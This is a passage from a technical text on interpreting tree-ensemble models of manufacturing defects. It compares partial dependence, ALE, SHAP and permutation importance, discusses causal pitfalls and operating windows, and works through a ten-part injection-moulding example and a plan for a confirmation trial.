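Partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE) curves both average over parts, so neither can show that a variable raises the score of some parts and lowers the score of others. A partial dependence curve can be flat because two opposite trends cancel out, as in the artificial data of Goldstein and colleagues. An ALE curve can be no more helpful.

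Apley considers a simple model that predicts x₁ times x₂, where both variables have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. Increasing x₁ raises the prediction when x₂ is positive and lowers it when x₂ is negative. The partial dependence curve for x₁ averages over all values of x₂, so it is flat at zero. The ALE curve is ρ(x₁² − 1)/2, which is U-shaped when ρ is positive. In that case, x₂ tends to be high where x₁ is high, so the prediction rises with x₁. Where x₁ is low, x₂ tends to be low too, so the prediction falls as x₁ increases. Both curves are correct by their own definitions, but an engineer who saw only one could set the machine badly. Apley advises against interpreting the curves separately when variables interact strongly.

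A wide spread of changes within an ALE bin is a warning sign that the average can misrepresent individual parts. In the middle bin of the packing-time example, all three parts drop by exactly 1/3, so the average matches each part's change. In the last bin, three parts drop by 1/3 and one does not change, so the average is −1/4, which matches none of them. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* plots this kind of spread next to the curves, then splits the data into regions where it is small and draws a separate ALE curve for each.

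*Effector*, a Python package by Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), automates the splitting for both kinds of curve. Their example is a neural network that predicts hourly bike-share rentals. The average curve for the hour of the day combines morning and evening peaks on working days with a single leisure peak on other days. One curve per variable accounted for 70.3% of the variance in the model's predictions, and the splits raised this to 90.2%. The program rejects a split that adds less than one percentage point. It rejected a split of the curve for the year because the split for the hour already covered the same interaction.

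In the ten-part example, one split at 245 °C is enough. Within both the hot group and the cool group, only packing time affects the score, so two packing-time curves reproduce every score exactly. On a production line with few failures, though, each extra region leaves fewer defective parts per curve, so I would stop after one or two splits.

### Adding the curves back together

The percentages from Gkolemis and colleagues suggest a general check. If a set of curves describes a model well, their sum should roughly match the model's predictions. For each part, the analyst takes each curve's height at the part's recorded value, subtracts that curve's average, and adds the results to the model's average score. R² measures how much of the variation in the model's actual scores these sums reproduce. It is 1 for a perfect match and negative if the sums do worse than giving every part the average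 score.

In the ten-part example, the two partial dependence curves together reach an R² of 0.875. The remaining 0.125 is the H² calculated earlier, since the model has only two variables. The sums of the curves exceed 0.5 only for parts 5 and 6, so they raise the same alarms as the model. With the bins used above and a temperature bin edge at 245 °C, the two ALE curves reach 0.81, so avoiding extrapolation does not guarantee a better description of the recorded parts.

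Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned this check into a systematic test. They drew the curves from training data and scored their sums on held-out cases, fitting only the overall level. They proved that if the variables are independent, the summed partial dependence curves are the best description that one curve per variable can give, so any shortfall comes from interactions. They also confirmed that the test reacts to bad curves by shuffling the values along each partial dependence curve, which lowered the average R² on real data from 0.70 to −0.65.

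To test the effect of correlation, they generated 2,000 cases with eight variables, with interactions contributing about a fifth of the signal. They trained four kinds of model and raised the correlation between every pair of variables in steps. The table shows the results at the highest correlation, 0.85. The last column gives the relative improvement in R² from multiplying each curve by a fitted weight.

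| Model | R² of the summed curves | Gain from fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.905 | 3.9% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.885 | 7.1% |
| Support vector machine | 0.623 | 38% |
| Neural network | 0.541 | 59% |

Selbæk and Hammer suggest a reason for the difference. A tree ensemble can only return values based on its leaves, so its scores stay within the range it learned, even far from the data. The other two models are smooth functions that can give values that are too high or too low where there is no data, which would stretch or shrink their curves. They did not test this explanation directly, but the large gains from rescaling are consistent with it.

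The result is encouraging for factories that use tree ensembles, but a high R² shows only that the curves describe the model well for parts like the recorded ones. The held-out cases had the same correlations as the training data, so hardly any of them lay in the empty corners. In the ten-part example, an R² of 0.875 is no evidence about hot parts with short packing, so the analyst still has to count the parts near each point.

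SHAP values are computed for single cases, so Selbæk and Hammer averaged them within 20 bins of each variable to make curves. On 13 real data sets, these curves had the highest average R², at 0.80. ALE reached 0.71 and partial dependence 0.70, which are too close to rank. LIME, which fits a small linear model around each case, had the lowest, at 0.54. SHAP leads only when variables are correlated. On the five artificial data sets with independent variables, partial dependence was slightly better every time.

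Most of that lead comes from differences in scale. With fitted weights, SHAP reached 0.82 and the other two about 0.81, and for the tree ensembles the gap was around 0.01. An engineer looking for the packing time at which the score drops would therefore lose little by using partial dependence or ALE. Selbæk and Hammer excluded one data set from the averages because partial dependence failed so badly on it for a support vector machine that this single result dominated them. They acknowledge that the exclusion discards the clearest real example of the failure they were studying.

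For a factory's own model, the fitted weights help show why a sum of curves fits the model poorly. If the weights improve R² clearly, correlation is probably distorting the curves. If they barely help and R² is still low, the missing part is mostly interaction, and splitting the parts into regions or drawing two-variable maps should recover some of it. In the ten-part example, the weights raise R² only from 0.875 to 0.879, which correctly points to the interaction in tree C. Gains are not comparable between types of model. With independent variables, fitting the weights lowered R² by between 1.5% and 4.1% for Selbæk and Hammer's random forests, so for a forest even a gain of 1% can indicate correlation.

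## Ranking process variables by importance

A factory table with 45 columns gives 45 partial dependence curves, more than most engineers will study closely, so an importance ranking helps them choose where to start. Common ranking methods can give different results for the same model because they measure different things. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, trained a random forest on 731 days of bike rentals and ranked its variables in two ways, by shuffling each variable's values and by retraining the model without it. Both rankings had temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the records began in the top six, but in different positions.

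### Four measures

Impurity reduction adds up how well the splits on a variable sorted the training parts:

importance = sum over the variable's splits of (share of parts reaching the split × drop in Gini impurity) / number of trees

In the three-tree model, the split at 245 °C in tree B lowers the impurity from 0.42 to 0.24, a drop of 0.18. Tree C makes the same split and then divides the hot half of the parts by packing time, which lowers the impurity by another 0.11. Tree A's split on packing time lowers it by 0.08. Averaged over the three trees, melt temperature scores 0.12 and packing time 0.06.

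This measure is a by-product of training, but it depends on details that don't affect the predictions. If tree C split on packing time before temperature, it would classify every possible part the same way, but packing time's importance in the tree would fall from 0.11 to 0.003. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) shows that a variable's importance under such measures can even fall when the model is changed so that the variable has a larger effect on the predictions.

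Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced along with random forests, is the loss of accuracy when the analyst shuffles one variable's values among the parts:

importance = accuracy on the recorded parts − average accuracy after shuffling

When melt temperature is shuffled at random, each part has an even chance of getting a value above 245 °C. The model then falsely flags each of parts 1 to 4 half the time, which adds two errors on average. It misses each of parts 5 and 6 half the time, which adds one more, and it still misses part 7. That makes four errors in ten on average, so accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and the importance is 0.30.

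Shuffling packing time changes predictions only for the five hot parts, each of which has a 6 in 10 chance of getting at most 2.5 s. The model then misses each of parts 5, 6 and 7 four times in ten and wrongly flags each of parts 8 and 9 six times in ten. It makes 2.4 errors on average, so accuracy falls to 0.76 and the importance is 0.14.

The third measure is the loss of accuracy when the analyst removes a column and trains a new model. The three hand-made trees cannot be retrained, so this example uses the tree grown earlier on the ten parts. That tree uses only melt temperature, so removing packing time does not change its accuracy. Without temperature, no tree can get more than eight parts right, because parts 4 and 5 share a packing time of 2.2 s, parts 7 and 8 share 2.8 s, and each pair has opposite verdicts. The importance is therefore 0.20 for temperature and 0 for packing time.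 These values come from the training parts, and a real comparison would use unseen ones.

Retraining without a sensor's data tests whether a factory could do without that sensor, but it gives little information about the model already in use, which may rely heavily on a column that another column could replace.

### SHAP values

The fourth measure starts with SHAP values for individual parts. A SHAP value is one variable's share of the difference between a part's score and the average score. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a payout among players.

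The calculation begins with the model's average score, as if nothing were known about the part. It then fills in the part's values one variable at a time and credits each change in the average prediction to the variable just filled in. Since the credit depends on the order, the SHAP value is the average over all orders:

SHAP value of a variable = average over all orders of (average prediction with the variable filled in − average prediction just before)

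When only one variable is fixed, the average prediction is a point on that variable's partial dependence curve. For part 5, the curve values are 0.33 at its packing time of 2.2 s and 0.63 at its melt temperature of 250 °C. The average score is 0.33, and the part's own score is 0.67.

| Order | Credit to temperature | Credit to packing time |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 0.63 − 0.33 = 0.30 | 0.67 − 0.63 = 0.03 |
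| Packing time first | 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.33 | 0.33 − 0.33 = 0 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Apart from rounding, the two shares add up to 1/3, the amount by which part 5's score exceeds the average.

For 45 variables, the definition involves about 35 trillion combinations. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, made the calculation practical for tree ensembles with TreeExplainer, which works through the trees' branches instead of every combination. By default, their program estimated the averages from the training parts that followed each branch. This shortcut also distorts partial dependence curves, and for part 5 it gives 0.28 and 0.05. TreeExplainer also has an option that treats the variables as independent, as the table does. An analyst should note which version produced a ranking.

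To rank the variables, the analyst averages each variable's absolute SHAP values over all parts. Melt temperature ranks first on all four measures.

| Measure | Melt temperature | Packing time |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity reduction | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Permutation importance | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Retraining (grown tree) | 0.20 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The agreement between the two measures is partly luck. SHAP values measure how much a variable affects the model's scores, whether or not the scores are right, while permutation importance measures how much the variable contributes to accuracy. Tree A uses only packing time, which has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.42 in that tree. Its permutation importance is −0.18, because tree A predicts so poorly that shuffling packing time raises the accuracy from 0.40 to 0.58.

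A small average SHAP value doesn't prove that the model ignores a variable. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model on ring-shaped data whose predictions depend on a variable that has a SHAP value of zero at every point of the ring. SHAP also evaluates the model at points off the ring, and they chose its values there so that the contributions cancelled. Their remedy is to shuffle every column separately before computing the SHAP values, after which a small average does justify dropping the variable. But shuffling creates many rows that describe impossible parts, so the remedy is better for deciding what to discard than for ranking what matters in production.

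### Columns with many values

Impurity reduction favours variables with many possible split points. A column of ten different random numbers gives a tree nine places to split the ten parts, and about one time in four the best of these splits would separate good from defective parts at least as well as the split at 245 °C. A random yes-or-no column that divides the parts into two groups of five has only one split, which would do at least as well one time in six.

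Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested importance measures on 120 simulated cases with five variables, none related to the outcome. One variable was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 runs, impurity reduction strongly favoured the continuous variable and those with many categories. Permutation importance averaged close to zero for all five, as it should, but it varied most between runs for the variable with 20 categories, so a single run could still rank that variable too high or too low.

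This bias could rank a useful yes-or-no variable, such as which of two mould cavities made the part, below an irrelevant temperature recorded to a tenth of a degree. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) warns of the same problem with gender and age. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* that deep trees make the bias worse. In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) offer a corrected Gini importance that is almost as fast to compute as the original. SHAP rankings are also biased, and *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) tests a variant that penalizes variables with unstable contributions. The variant reduces the bias but, according to the paper, does not remove every source of it.

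### Near-duplicate sensors

Suppose the barrel has two temperature sensors with identical readings, and that tree B uses one and tree C the other. The model's predictions stay the same, but the rankings change in ways that depend on the measure. Impurity reduction gives each sensor 0.060, half the original sensor's score, so packing time moves into first place with 0.061. Retraining without one of the sensors gives that sensor a score of zero, because the other can replace it. Shuffling either sensor alone lowers accuracy by 0.25, and shuffling both together lowers it by 0.30.

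According to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), a few variables in a correlated group may also take on the importance of the whole group and mask the others. An engineer using such a ranking might investigate one heating zone of the barrel and overlook its neighbour, even though the two are nearly indistinguishable in the data.

Shapley-based methods can assign importance to a variable that has no effect on the outcome. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) simulated 10,000 cases with two variables that had a correlation of 0.6, only one of which affected the outcome. SAGE, which divides a model's predictive performance among the variables much as SHAP divides a prediction, still assigned importance to the irrelevant variable.

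Whether correlated sensors should all rank high depends on the purpose of the ranking. Someone looking for the area of the machine where a problem arises may want every sensor near it to rank high, but someone deciding which sensor to remove needs to know what each one adds to the others. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* reaches a similar conclusion for genetics, where a high score for a whole group of correlated markers can help to locate the relevant variant.

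### Impossible parts and the TRIP test

Shuffling temperature adds three errors to the model's one, and half of the added errors come from parts 1, 2 and 3. When shuffling gives one of these parts a high temperature, the part combines short packing with hot melt, which no part in the data does. The model flags it, and this counts as an error because the real part, made with a cool melt, passed inspection. But the model may well be right that parts made this way would be defective. If altered parts with this combination counted as unchanged, temperature's importance would fall from 0.30 to 0.15 and packing time's from 0.14 to 0.11.

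Hooker and Mentch measured how correlation between variables affects importance rankings, using 2,000 simulated cases with ten variables. Five variables had the same true effect, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The random forest's permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a variable whose true effect was 20% larger. They suggest retraining the model or shuffling a variable only among cases with similar values of the other variables. Strobl's group had proposed the second method, conditional permutation importance, in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008).

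On real data, restricting the shuffles can change a random forest's ranking very little, as Borgonovo and colleagues found with house prices around Boston. In a linear model with interaction terms, the same restriction cut one variable's importance from about 220 to 0.72. That model also gave a single variable a SHAP value of 448 for one house, although the house's predicted price was 6.0.

Conditional shuffling and retraining are slow, so it helps to know when the quick method is good enough. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, devised a test for this, whose name stands for Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation. Because a tree predicts from the training parts in the same leaf, the test measures extrapolation by how far away those parts are. It has four steps:

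1. Add a column of random numbers to the table and train the forest.
2. Shuffle one variable. For every altered part, calculate the average distance to the training parts that share its leaves, over all trees.
3. Do the same after shuffling the random column, which is unrelated to everything else and so shows the distance to expect without extrapolation.
4. Compare the two distances part by part. Swap the labels "variable" and "random column" at random within each pair, many times, and count how often the average difference is at least as extreme as the real one. That share is the p-value, and a low one means that the importance score is unreliable.

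In the three-tree model, dividing each variable by its range puts seconds and degrees on the same scale. The average distance between part 1 and the parts in its leaves is then 0.39. Raising part 1's temperature from 230 to 255 °C increases this distance to 0.75, because tree A still groups it with the cool parts, while trees B and C group it with hot parts that had longer packing times.

Foote and Krizanc tried the test on simulated tables of 500 cases and eight variables, using conditional permutation importance as the reference. When two variables had a correlation of 0.75 and the rest were independent, the p-values for the pair were at most 0.0002 and the median p-values for the others were well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between the sine and cosine of one angle, which are completely dependent but uncorrelated. In the hardest table, six of the eight variables formed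 two correlated groups. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the two independent variables last, while the reference ranked them first, and the p-values indicated which scores were unreliable.

The test works poorly on tables with many columns because distances lose their meaning. In tables of 50 to 150 cases, the p-values of correlated variables rose as the number of variables grew from 10 to 250, until the test could no longer identify them. In such cases, Foote and Krizanc combine the columns into a few components before testing, but an operator can't adjust a component. A table like SECOM, with 590 measurements, would need that step.

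There is also no fixed cut-off, and the researchers leave the decision to the analyst. At a correlation of 0.25, the middle half of the p-values ran from about 0.3 to 0.7, while the importance scores were slightly inflated. The result also depends on how the analyst scales the variables and measures distance, and the researchers have not yet studied these effects. The test detects only extrapolation, so an importance score can pass it and still be wrong because the importance is split between two sensors.

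### Making a ranking

For a production line, permutation importance is a sensible starting point, with these precautions:

1. **Replace accuracy as the yardstick.** Shuffling a variable could silence every alarm of Hong and colleagues' moulding model and cost just one more error. The cost of the errors at the chosen threshold, or log-loss, shows the damage.
2. **Use unseen parts, preferably from later dates.** On the training parts, a variable also gets credit for the chance patterns that the model has memorised.
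3. **Repeat the shuffles and the training, and print the range of each score.** If two ranges overlap widely, their order means little. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* shows that, with retraining, most of the error in the scores comes from the model's own imperfections, so ranking a combination of several models is better than averaging their rankings.
4. **Group sensors that move together.** The analyst should shuffle all the columns of a group in the same order, which keeps their readings consistent with each other, and rank the group as one item.
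5. **Compare the scores with those of useless columns.** No natural value separates important variables from unimportant ones, and a "top 15" always has 15 members. Müller, Hornung and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowVIMP*, add a shuffled copy of every variable, train repeatedly and test whether each original beats the copies. Boruta, the algorithm behind the carpet study's variable selection, shuffles each copy separately. Their method shuffles all copies in the same order, so the copies stay as correlated as the originals.
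6. **Compare with a second ranking.** If a group scores high when shuffled but low when the model is retrained without it, other columns can stand in for it. If it has large SHAP values but little permutation importance, it moves the scores without making the predictions better.

The analyst should choose both ranking methods before seeing the results. In a survey that Ewald and colleagues cite, practitioners mostly chose between explanation methods for superficial reasons, such as publication year or whether the output matched their existing beliefs.

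### Direction and limits

An operator can't learn from a ranking that puts melt temperature first whether to heat or cool the melt, or where to stop. Every number in the table of four measures would be the same if the temperature scale were reversed in the data and the trees, so that cool melts caused the alarms. The numbers would also be the same if every temperature and every limit were 20 °C higher.

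A SHAP summary plot restores the direction of each variable's effect, because it positions each part's dot by SHAP value and colours it by the variable's value. For melt temperature, the hot parts would lie on the right, between +0.23 and +0.32, and the cool parts on the left. Lundberg and colleagues note that the plot also shows rare but large effects. In their model of death rates, some medical measurements ranked low overall but mattered a great deal for a few people. A fault that affects one part in 500 would rank low in the same way.

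The limits have to come from rules or curves. Selbæk and Hammer note that two sets of curves can give each variable exactly the same importance and still have different shapes.

Neither the ranking nor a flagged part's SHAP values show which change in settings would clear its alarm. SHAP attributes 0.32 of part 5's score to temperature and only 0.02 to packing time, because the part's packing time of 2.2 s barely shifts the model's average score. Yet packing the part for 2.8 s would cut its score from 2/3 to 1/3, and the model would pass it.

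## From an explanation to the cause of a defect

Packing part 5 for 2.8 s would clear its alarm, but part 7 had that packing time and the same melt temperature as part 5, and it failed inspection. A change that clears an alarm may not prevent the sink mark, so an engineer who wants better parts has to know what causes the defect.

For part 5, common explanation methods disagree on whether temperature matters more than packing time. The score on the part's single-part (ICE) curve for packing time falls from 1 at short times to 1/3 at long ones. The score on its temperature curve is 0 up to 245 °C and 2/3 above that. Both curves have a range of 0.67, so the variables tie by this measure. But the part's SHAP values are 0.32 for temperature and only 0.02 for packing time.

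The range of an ICE curve measures how much a variable could change the prediction in either direction. Half of the range for packing time comes from shortening it, which would raise the score. A SHAP value measures how far the variable's current value moves this part's prediction away from the average, and part 5's packing time is typical of the ten parts.

Changing which parts are included in the average can reverse the SHAP result. If the average includes only the five hot parts, the average score is 0.47. Temperature then gets a SHAP value of 0, because all five parts are hot, and packing time gets the whole difference of 0.20. An engineer who asks why part 5 differs from normal production needs a different answer from one who asks why it differs from other hot parts.

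### Six settings and 1,540 cycles

Muaz, Sajid and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality in Injection Moulding*, compared the two methods on a real machine. They varied six settings: injection speed, cooling time, packing pressure, packing time, mould temperature and melt temperature. They left out the sensor readings, so an operator could change every variable in the model. The outcome was the part's weight, about 12 g.

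The experiment tested 77 combinations of six settings. In 64 of them, every setting was moderately above or below its middle value. In 12, one setting went to its lowest or highest value while the other five stayed in the middle, and in the last, all six stayed in the middle. The machine made 20 parts with each combination, or 1,540 cycles in all. This design made the correlation between any two settings exactly zero, which almost never happens in ordinary production records.

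The researchers trained a random forest and a small neural network on 60% of the cycles and tested them on 30%. The forest's average error was 0.0037 g, or 0.031% of the part's weight, and the network's was 0.0051 g, or 0.043%. All the weights lie within about half a gram of each other, and the errors are still small as shares of that span, at 0.8% and 1.0%. But each combination of settings contributed six cycles to the test set, so both models had already trained on parts with identical settings, and the errors don't show how well they predict untried combinations. The network also did not always train well, since two of ten runs with different starting values got stuck at an error of about 0.086 g.

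In the forest's predictions, melt temperature interacts with both packing pressure and packing time. Raising the pressure from 347 to 453 bar changed the predicted weight by 0.12 g at 220 °C but by only 0.05 g at 247 °C. Lengthening the packing time from 1.03 to 3.03 s changed it by 0.49 g at 240 °C and by 0.25 g at 247 °C.

The experimental design gives reasons to doubt these predictions. The paper lists five values for each setting, and in a design of this kind the extreme values occur only in the 12 runs that change a single setting. Every part made at 220 °C therefore had the middle packing pressure, 400 bar, so the pressure effect the forest predicts at that temperature must come from parts made at other temperatures. Similarly, the shortest and longest packing times occurred only at 240 °C. At 247 °C, packing times ran from 1.67 to 2.38 s, and a forest's predictions stay flat beyond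 the last value in its training data. The predicted effect of packing time would therefore shrink at 247 °C even if packing time and temperature did not interact.

The paper's comparison of models supports this. Ridge regression, which gives each setting one straight-line effect, had an average error of 0.0056 g, almost as low as the neural network's. It cannot represent an interaction unless the analyst adds products of the settings to its inputs, and the paper mentions none. If a rise in pressure changed the weight by 0.12 g at one recorded temperature and 0.05 g at another, the best model without interactions would miss each of the four combinations of pressure and temperature by about 0.018 g, three times ridge regression's average error. The settings may well interact, but probably by less than the forest's predictions imply.

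### Whether SHAP found the cause

For every test part, Muaz and colleagues ranked the six settings by the spread of their ICE curves and again by absolute SHAP value. The ICE ranking put packing time first for every part, whichever setting had changed. When one setting differed from its middle value, the SHAP ranking put that setting first, except for cooling time in the forest. The forest showed the same pattern when it predicted the part's flatness instead of its weight. Muaz and colleagues conclude that SHAP identifies the correct cause and ICE can mislead.

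The conclusion follows almost entirely from how they define a cause. They assume that the middle values give the ideal weight, and when one setting departs from its middle value, they call that setting the cause. This definition identifies a cause in the 12 runs that change one setting, but not in the 64 combinations that change all six at once. Those combinations make up five-sixths of the experiment and look more like real production.

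A simple model shows why SHAP passes such a test. Suppose the weight is a constant plus a fixed slope times each setting, with no interactions. Then, for each setting,

ICE range = |slope| × (highest value − lowest value)

SHAP value = slope × (this part's value − average value)

In this design the average of every setting is its middle value. If only the mould temperature differs from its middle value, the other five settings have a SHAP value of zero, and mould temperature ranks first however small its effect. The ICE ranges are the same for every part, so the setting with the largest possible effect always ranks first by ICE range. The two rankings would disagree in the same way without interactions between settings, although Muaz and colleagues attribute the disagreement to them. Cooling time probably failed the test because it hardly affects the forest's predictions, so small random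 differences can push the SHAP values of other settings above its own.

The ICE ranking also correctly placed packing time first by its effect on weight, and Muaz and colleagues accept that adjusting it is a reasonable way to change the weight. They object that if the melt temperature has drifted and the operator compensates with packing time, the weight may recover while the flatness or another property gets worse. Returning the drifted setting to its old value avoids this, and it is good advice for a machine with a known good set-up. On such a machine, though, an operator can find a changed setting without any model by comparing the control screen with the setting sheet.

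Production is harder because the average part is not necessarily a good one. If the melt has been too hot all month, a hot melt is normal and gets a small SHAP value on every defective part. An analyst can reduce this problem by averaging over a known good run of the same product and material. Correlated settings remain a problem because they lead both methods to score combinations that the machine never used.

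### When a curve shows the effect of a change

Partial dependence curves look as if they answer the engineer's question directly, since they show the average prediction when everybody's packing time is set to 2.8 s. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, examine when this reading is justified. They start from a coincidence. In causal inference, the back-door adjustment formula of the computer scientist Judea Pearl gives the expected outcome of an intervention from records alone:

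expected outcome if X is set to x = average over C of [expected outcome when X = x and the other variables are C]

Replacing the expression in brackets with the model's prediction gives Friedman's formula for partial dependence. The partial dependence curve then shows the effect of changing X if the model predicts well, none of the other variables is an effect of X, and together they account for every common cause of X and the outcome.

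Factory tables easily break the first condition. Longer packing prevents sink marks and also makes a part heavier. If the table has a column for part weight, the packing-time curve compares parts with different packing times but the same weight. The curve could be nearly flat, and an engineer might conclude that packing time doesn't matter. A column for peak mould pressure causes the same problem, because the pressure also depends on the settings.

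Zhao and Hastie show how large the difference can be with house prices around Boston. In the raw data, prices were higher further from the city's employment centres. But the forest's ICE curves, which hold crime and the other recorded attributes fixed, showed predicted prices falling with distance, mainly very close to the city. The raw trend includes everything that changes with distance, while the curves show only the part that remains when the other attributes stay the same. An engineer usually wants the whole effect of a setting, so the analyst should retrain the model without any column that the setting influences before drawing the setting's curve.

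The second condition fails when operators adjust settings in response to problems. Suppose a new batch of resin shrinks more than usual. After 200 parts, the operator notices sink marks and lengthens the packing time.

| Resin | Packing time | Parts | Defective parts | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 2.2 s | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| New | 2.2 s | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| New | 2.8 s | 800 | 48 | 6% |

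Longer packing, the operator's remedy, halved the defect rate of the new resin. But if the table has no column for resin, the model learns that 3.7% of the parts with 2.2 s of packing fail and 6% of those with 2.8 s, so its curve rises with packing time. An engineer who followed the curve would shorten the packing, and the new resin's defect rate would rise again. With a resin column, the ensemble can learn that longer packing helped. The data still include no parts made from the usual resin with 2.8 s of packing, so the ICE curves for usual-resin parts are extrapolations at that packing time.

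Zhao and Hastie describe the same error in medicine. A model trained on pneumonia patients predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma, because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Factory data often lack the variable that would reveal such an error. Hong and colleagues, for example, note that their moulding study leaves out resin quality.

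Agreement between models cannot replace the missing column. In the Boston data, Zhao and Hastie found that house prices seemed insensitive to air pollution up to a certain level, where a random forest's predictions dropped sharply for practically every district. They leave open whether pollution or something that accompanies it caused the drop. The same uncertainty applies to a packing limit that shows up clearly in every ICE curve. Zhao and Hastie regard such curves as a source of hypotheses that should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

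A designed experiment like the one by Muaz and colleagues avoids the operator problem because the researchers chose the settings in advance. Its curves are therefore much better evidence about the process than curves from production records, at least within the tested combinations. However, to save time, the team grouped runs with the same mould or melt temperature, so a slow drift in the machine or the material could look like an effect of temperature.

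### Operating windows from decision paths

An operating window is a range within which an operator should keep a setting, and reversing a defect rule gives one. Under the reversed rule from the three-tree model, the operator can either keep the melt at 245 °C or below or pack for longer than 2.5 s. The analyst should use only rules about process settings, or replace a measured variable, such as peak mould pressure, with the settings that control it.

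Decision Path Search takes windows directly from the trees of a random forest. Al-Ebrahim introduced the method in a 2020 doctoral thesis at Swansea University, *Manufacturing Process Causal Knowledge Discovery using a Modified Random Forest-based Predictive Model*, and Al-Ebrahim and Ransing developed it further in *A scalable random forest (SRF) approach for non-linear predictive modelling* (2026). The forest predicts a penalty, such as the amount of shrinkage in a casting. In each tree, the program labels the quarter of the leaves with the lowest penalties "optimal" and the rest "avoidance". It collects the limits on each variable along the path from each leaf to the top of the tree, then merges them over all the trees into one optimal and one avoidance range per variable. Variables rank higher when these two ranges overlap less.

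The main industrial case had 60 samples of a nickel alloy casting and 16 variables, nearly all of them shares of chemical elements. The result was an optimal range for 11 variables, such as 0.096% to 0.111% for carbon, and an avoidance range for the other five.

The ranges treat each variable separately, so they don't show which conditions in a rule must hold together. Tree C of the ten-part example has two good leaves, one for a melt at or below 245 °C and one for a hotter melt with long packing. Merging their temperature limits makes every temperature appear optimal, even when packing is short.

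In the alloy results, the optimal range for aluminium is 3.129% to 3.262%, and the optimal range for aluminium and titanium combined is 6.277% to 6.477%. A foundry that aimed for the middle of both ranges would need about 3.18% titanium, which is near the centre of the titanium range to avoid, 3.113% to 3.230%.

Al-Ebrahim and Ransing call the windows hypotheses. They expect the exact limits to shift with the random seed and the sample, and want the foundry to try the windows in production and check them against specification and safety limits. This caution is sensible because the study had only 60 castings. An ordinary forest explained only 27% of the variation in shrinkage. Adding synthetic castings to the training data raised this to 75%, and the full method, which also tunes the number of trees, reached 87%. The 75% and 87% scores were measured on real castings that the model had not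 seen. The researchers also checked that the ranges agreed with predictions made without synthetic data.

Al-Ebrahim's thesis also compares proposed trials in advance by the odds of a desired result against an undesired one. In the ten-part example, the odds of a good part are 7 to 3 overall, 3 to 1 for the four parts with more than 2.5 s of packing, and 5 to 0 for the five parts with a melt temperature at or below 245 °C. These odds suggest trying the cooler melt, although they have the same weaknesses as the records used to calculate them.

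### Old parts are not a trial

Hong and colleagues used ICE curves to derive control ranges for windscreen mouldings, then checked the ranges by keeping only the test parts that already lay inside them. The strictest usable ranges from XGBoost kept 971 parts, of which two were defective (0.21%). Those from LightGBM kept 2,317 parts, of which three were defective (0.13%). The defect rate for the whole test set was 1.00%, and the paper reports the difference as a reduction.

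However, nobody changed the process to test these ranges. The calculation compares existing parts inside and outside the ranges, and those inside may have been better because of the resin, the week or the state of the mould. The result also depended heavily on the model. With the same tolerance, parts inside the XGBoost ranges had a defect rate of 0.88%, while parts inside the LightGBM ranges had a rate of 0.13%.

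Two stricter sets of LightGBM ranges contained no parts, and the paper infers from this that no defects occur there. The ten-part example shows why that inference is unsafe. Every part with at most 2.0 s of packing passed inspection, as did every part above 252.5 °C. Combining the two ranges gives short packing with a very hot melt, which is the untried combination that the model scores highest.

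A proposed window should therefore contain a reasonable number of recorded parts that meet all its limits at once. If it contains none, the analyst can widen it until it contains enough, or ask a process engineer whether a few trial parts are safe to make. Trial parts cost more, but they are the only way to learn about a region the factory has never used.

### Running a confirmation trial

For part 5, the simplest trial tests all four combinations of two melt temperatures and two packing times. All four are close to recorded parts. The table gives the model's scores.

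| Melt temperature | Packing time 2.2 s | Packing time 2.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| 250 °C | 2/3 (defect) | 1/3 (good) |
| 240 °C | 0 (good) | 0 (good) |

It helps to write these predictions down before the trial so that the results can prove them wrong. Part 7 already suggests that the prediction in the top right cell is wrong. If hot parts still have sink marks after 2.8 s of packing and cool ones do not, the engineer should lower the melt temperature and stop trusting the packing limit in the rule. Starting from part 5 and changing one setting at a time would take three combinations instead of four, but it would not show whether packing time still matters when the melt is cool.

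The trial has to include the old settings, because comparing new parts with last month's defect rate mixes the effect of the settings with everything else that has changed since. Temperatures take a while to settle, so it makes sense to make the parts in batches by temperature, discard the first ones after each change, and repeat each temperature on another day. The inspector shouldn't know which settings were used for each part. Somebody should also check for other faults, since a cooler melt flows less easily and may not fill the mould.

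A trial under normal conditions can need an impractical number of parts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the defect rate from 1% to 0.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, a factory would need about 4,700 parts per setting. With a 20-second cycle, each setting would take 26 hours of production. Far more parts fail under the conditions that a good defect rule describes. If the new setting cuts the defect rate there from 50% to 10%, about 20 parts per setting are enough, though they should come from more than one run.

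Measuring a quantity such as the depth of the sink mark reduces the number of parts needed, because every part provides information whether or not it fails.

### A trial on a semiconductor line

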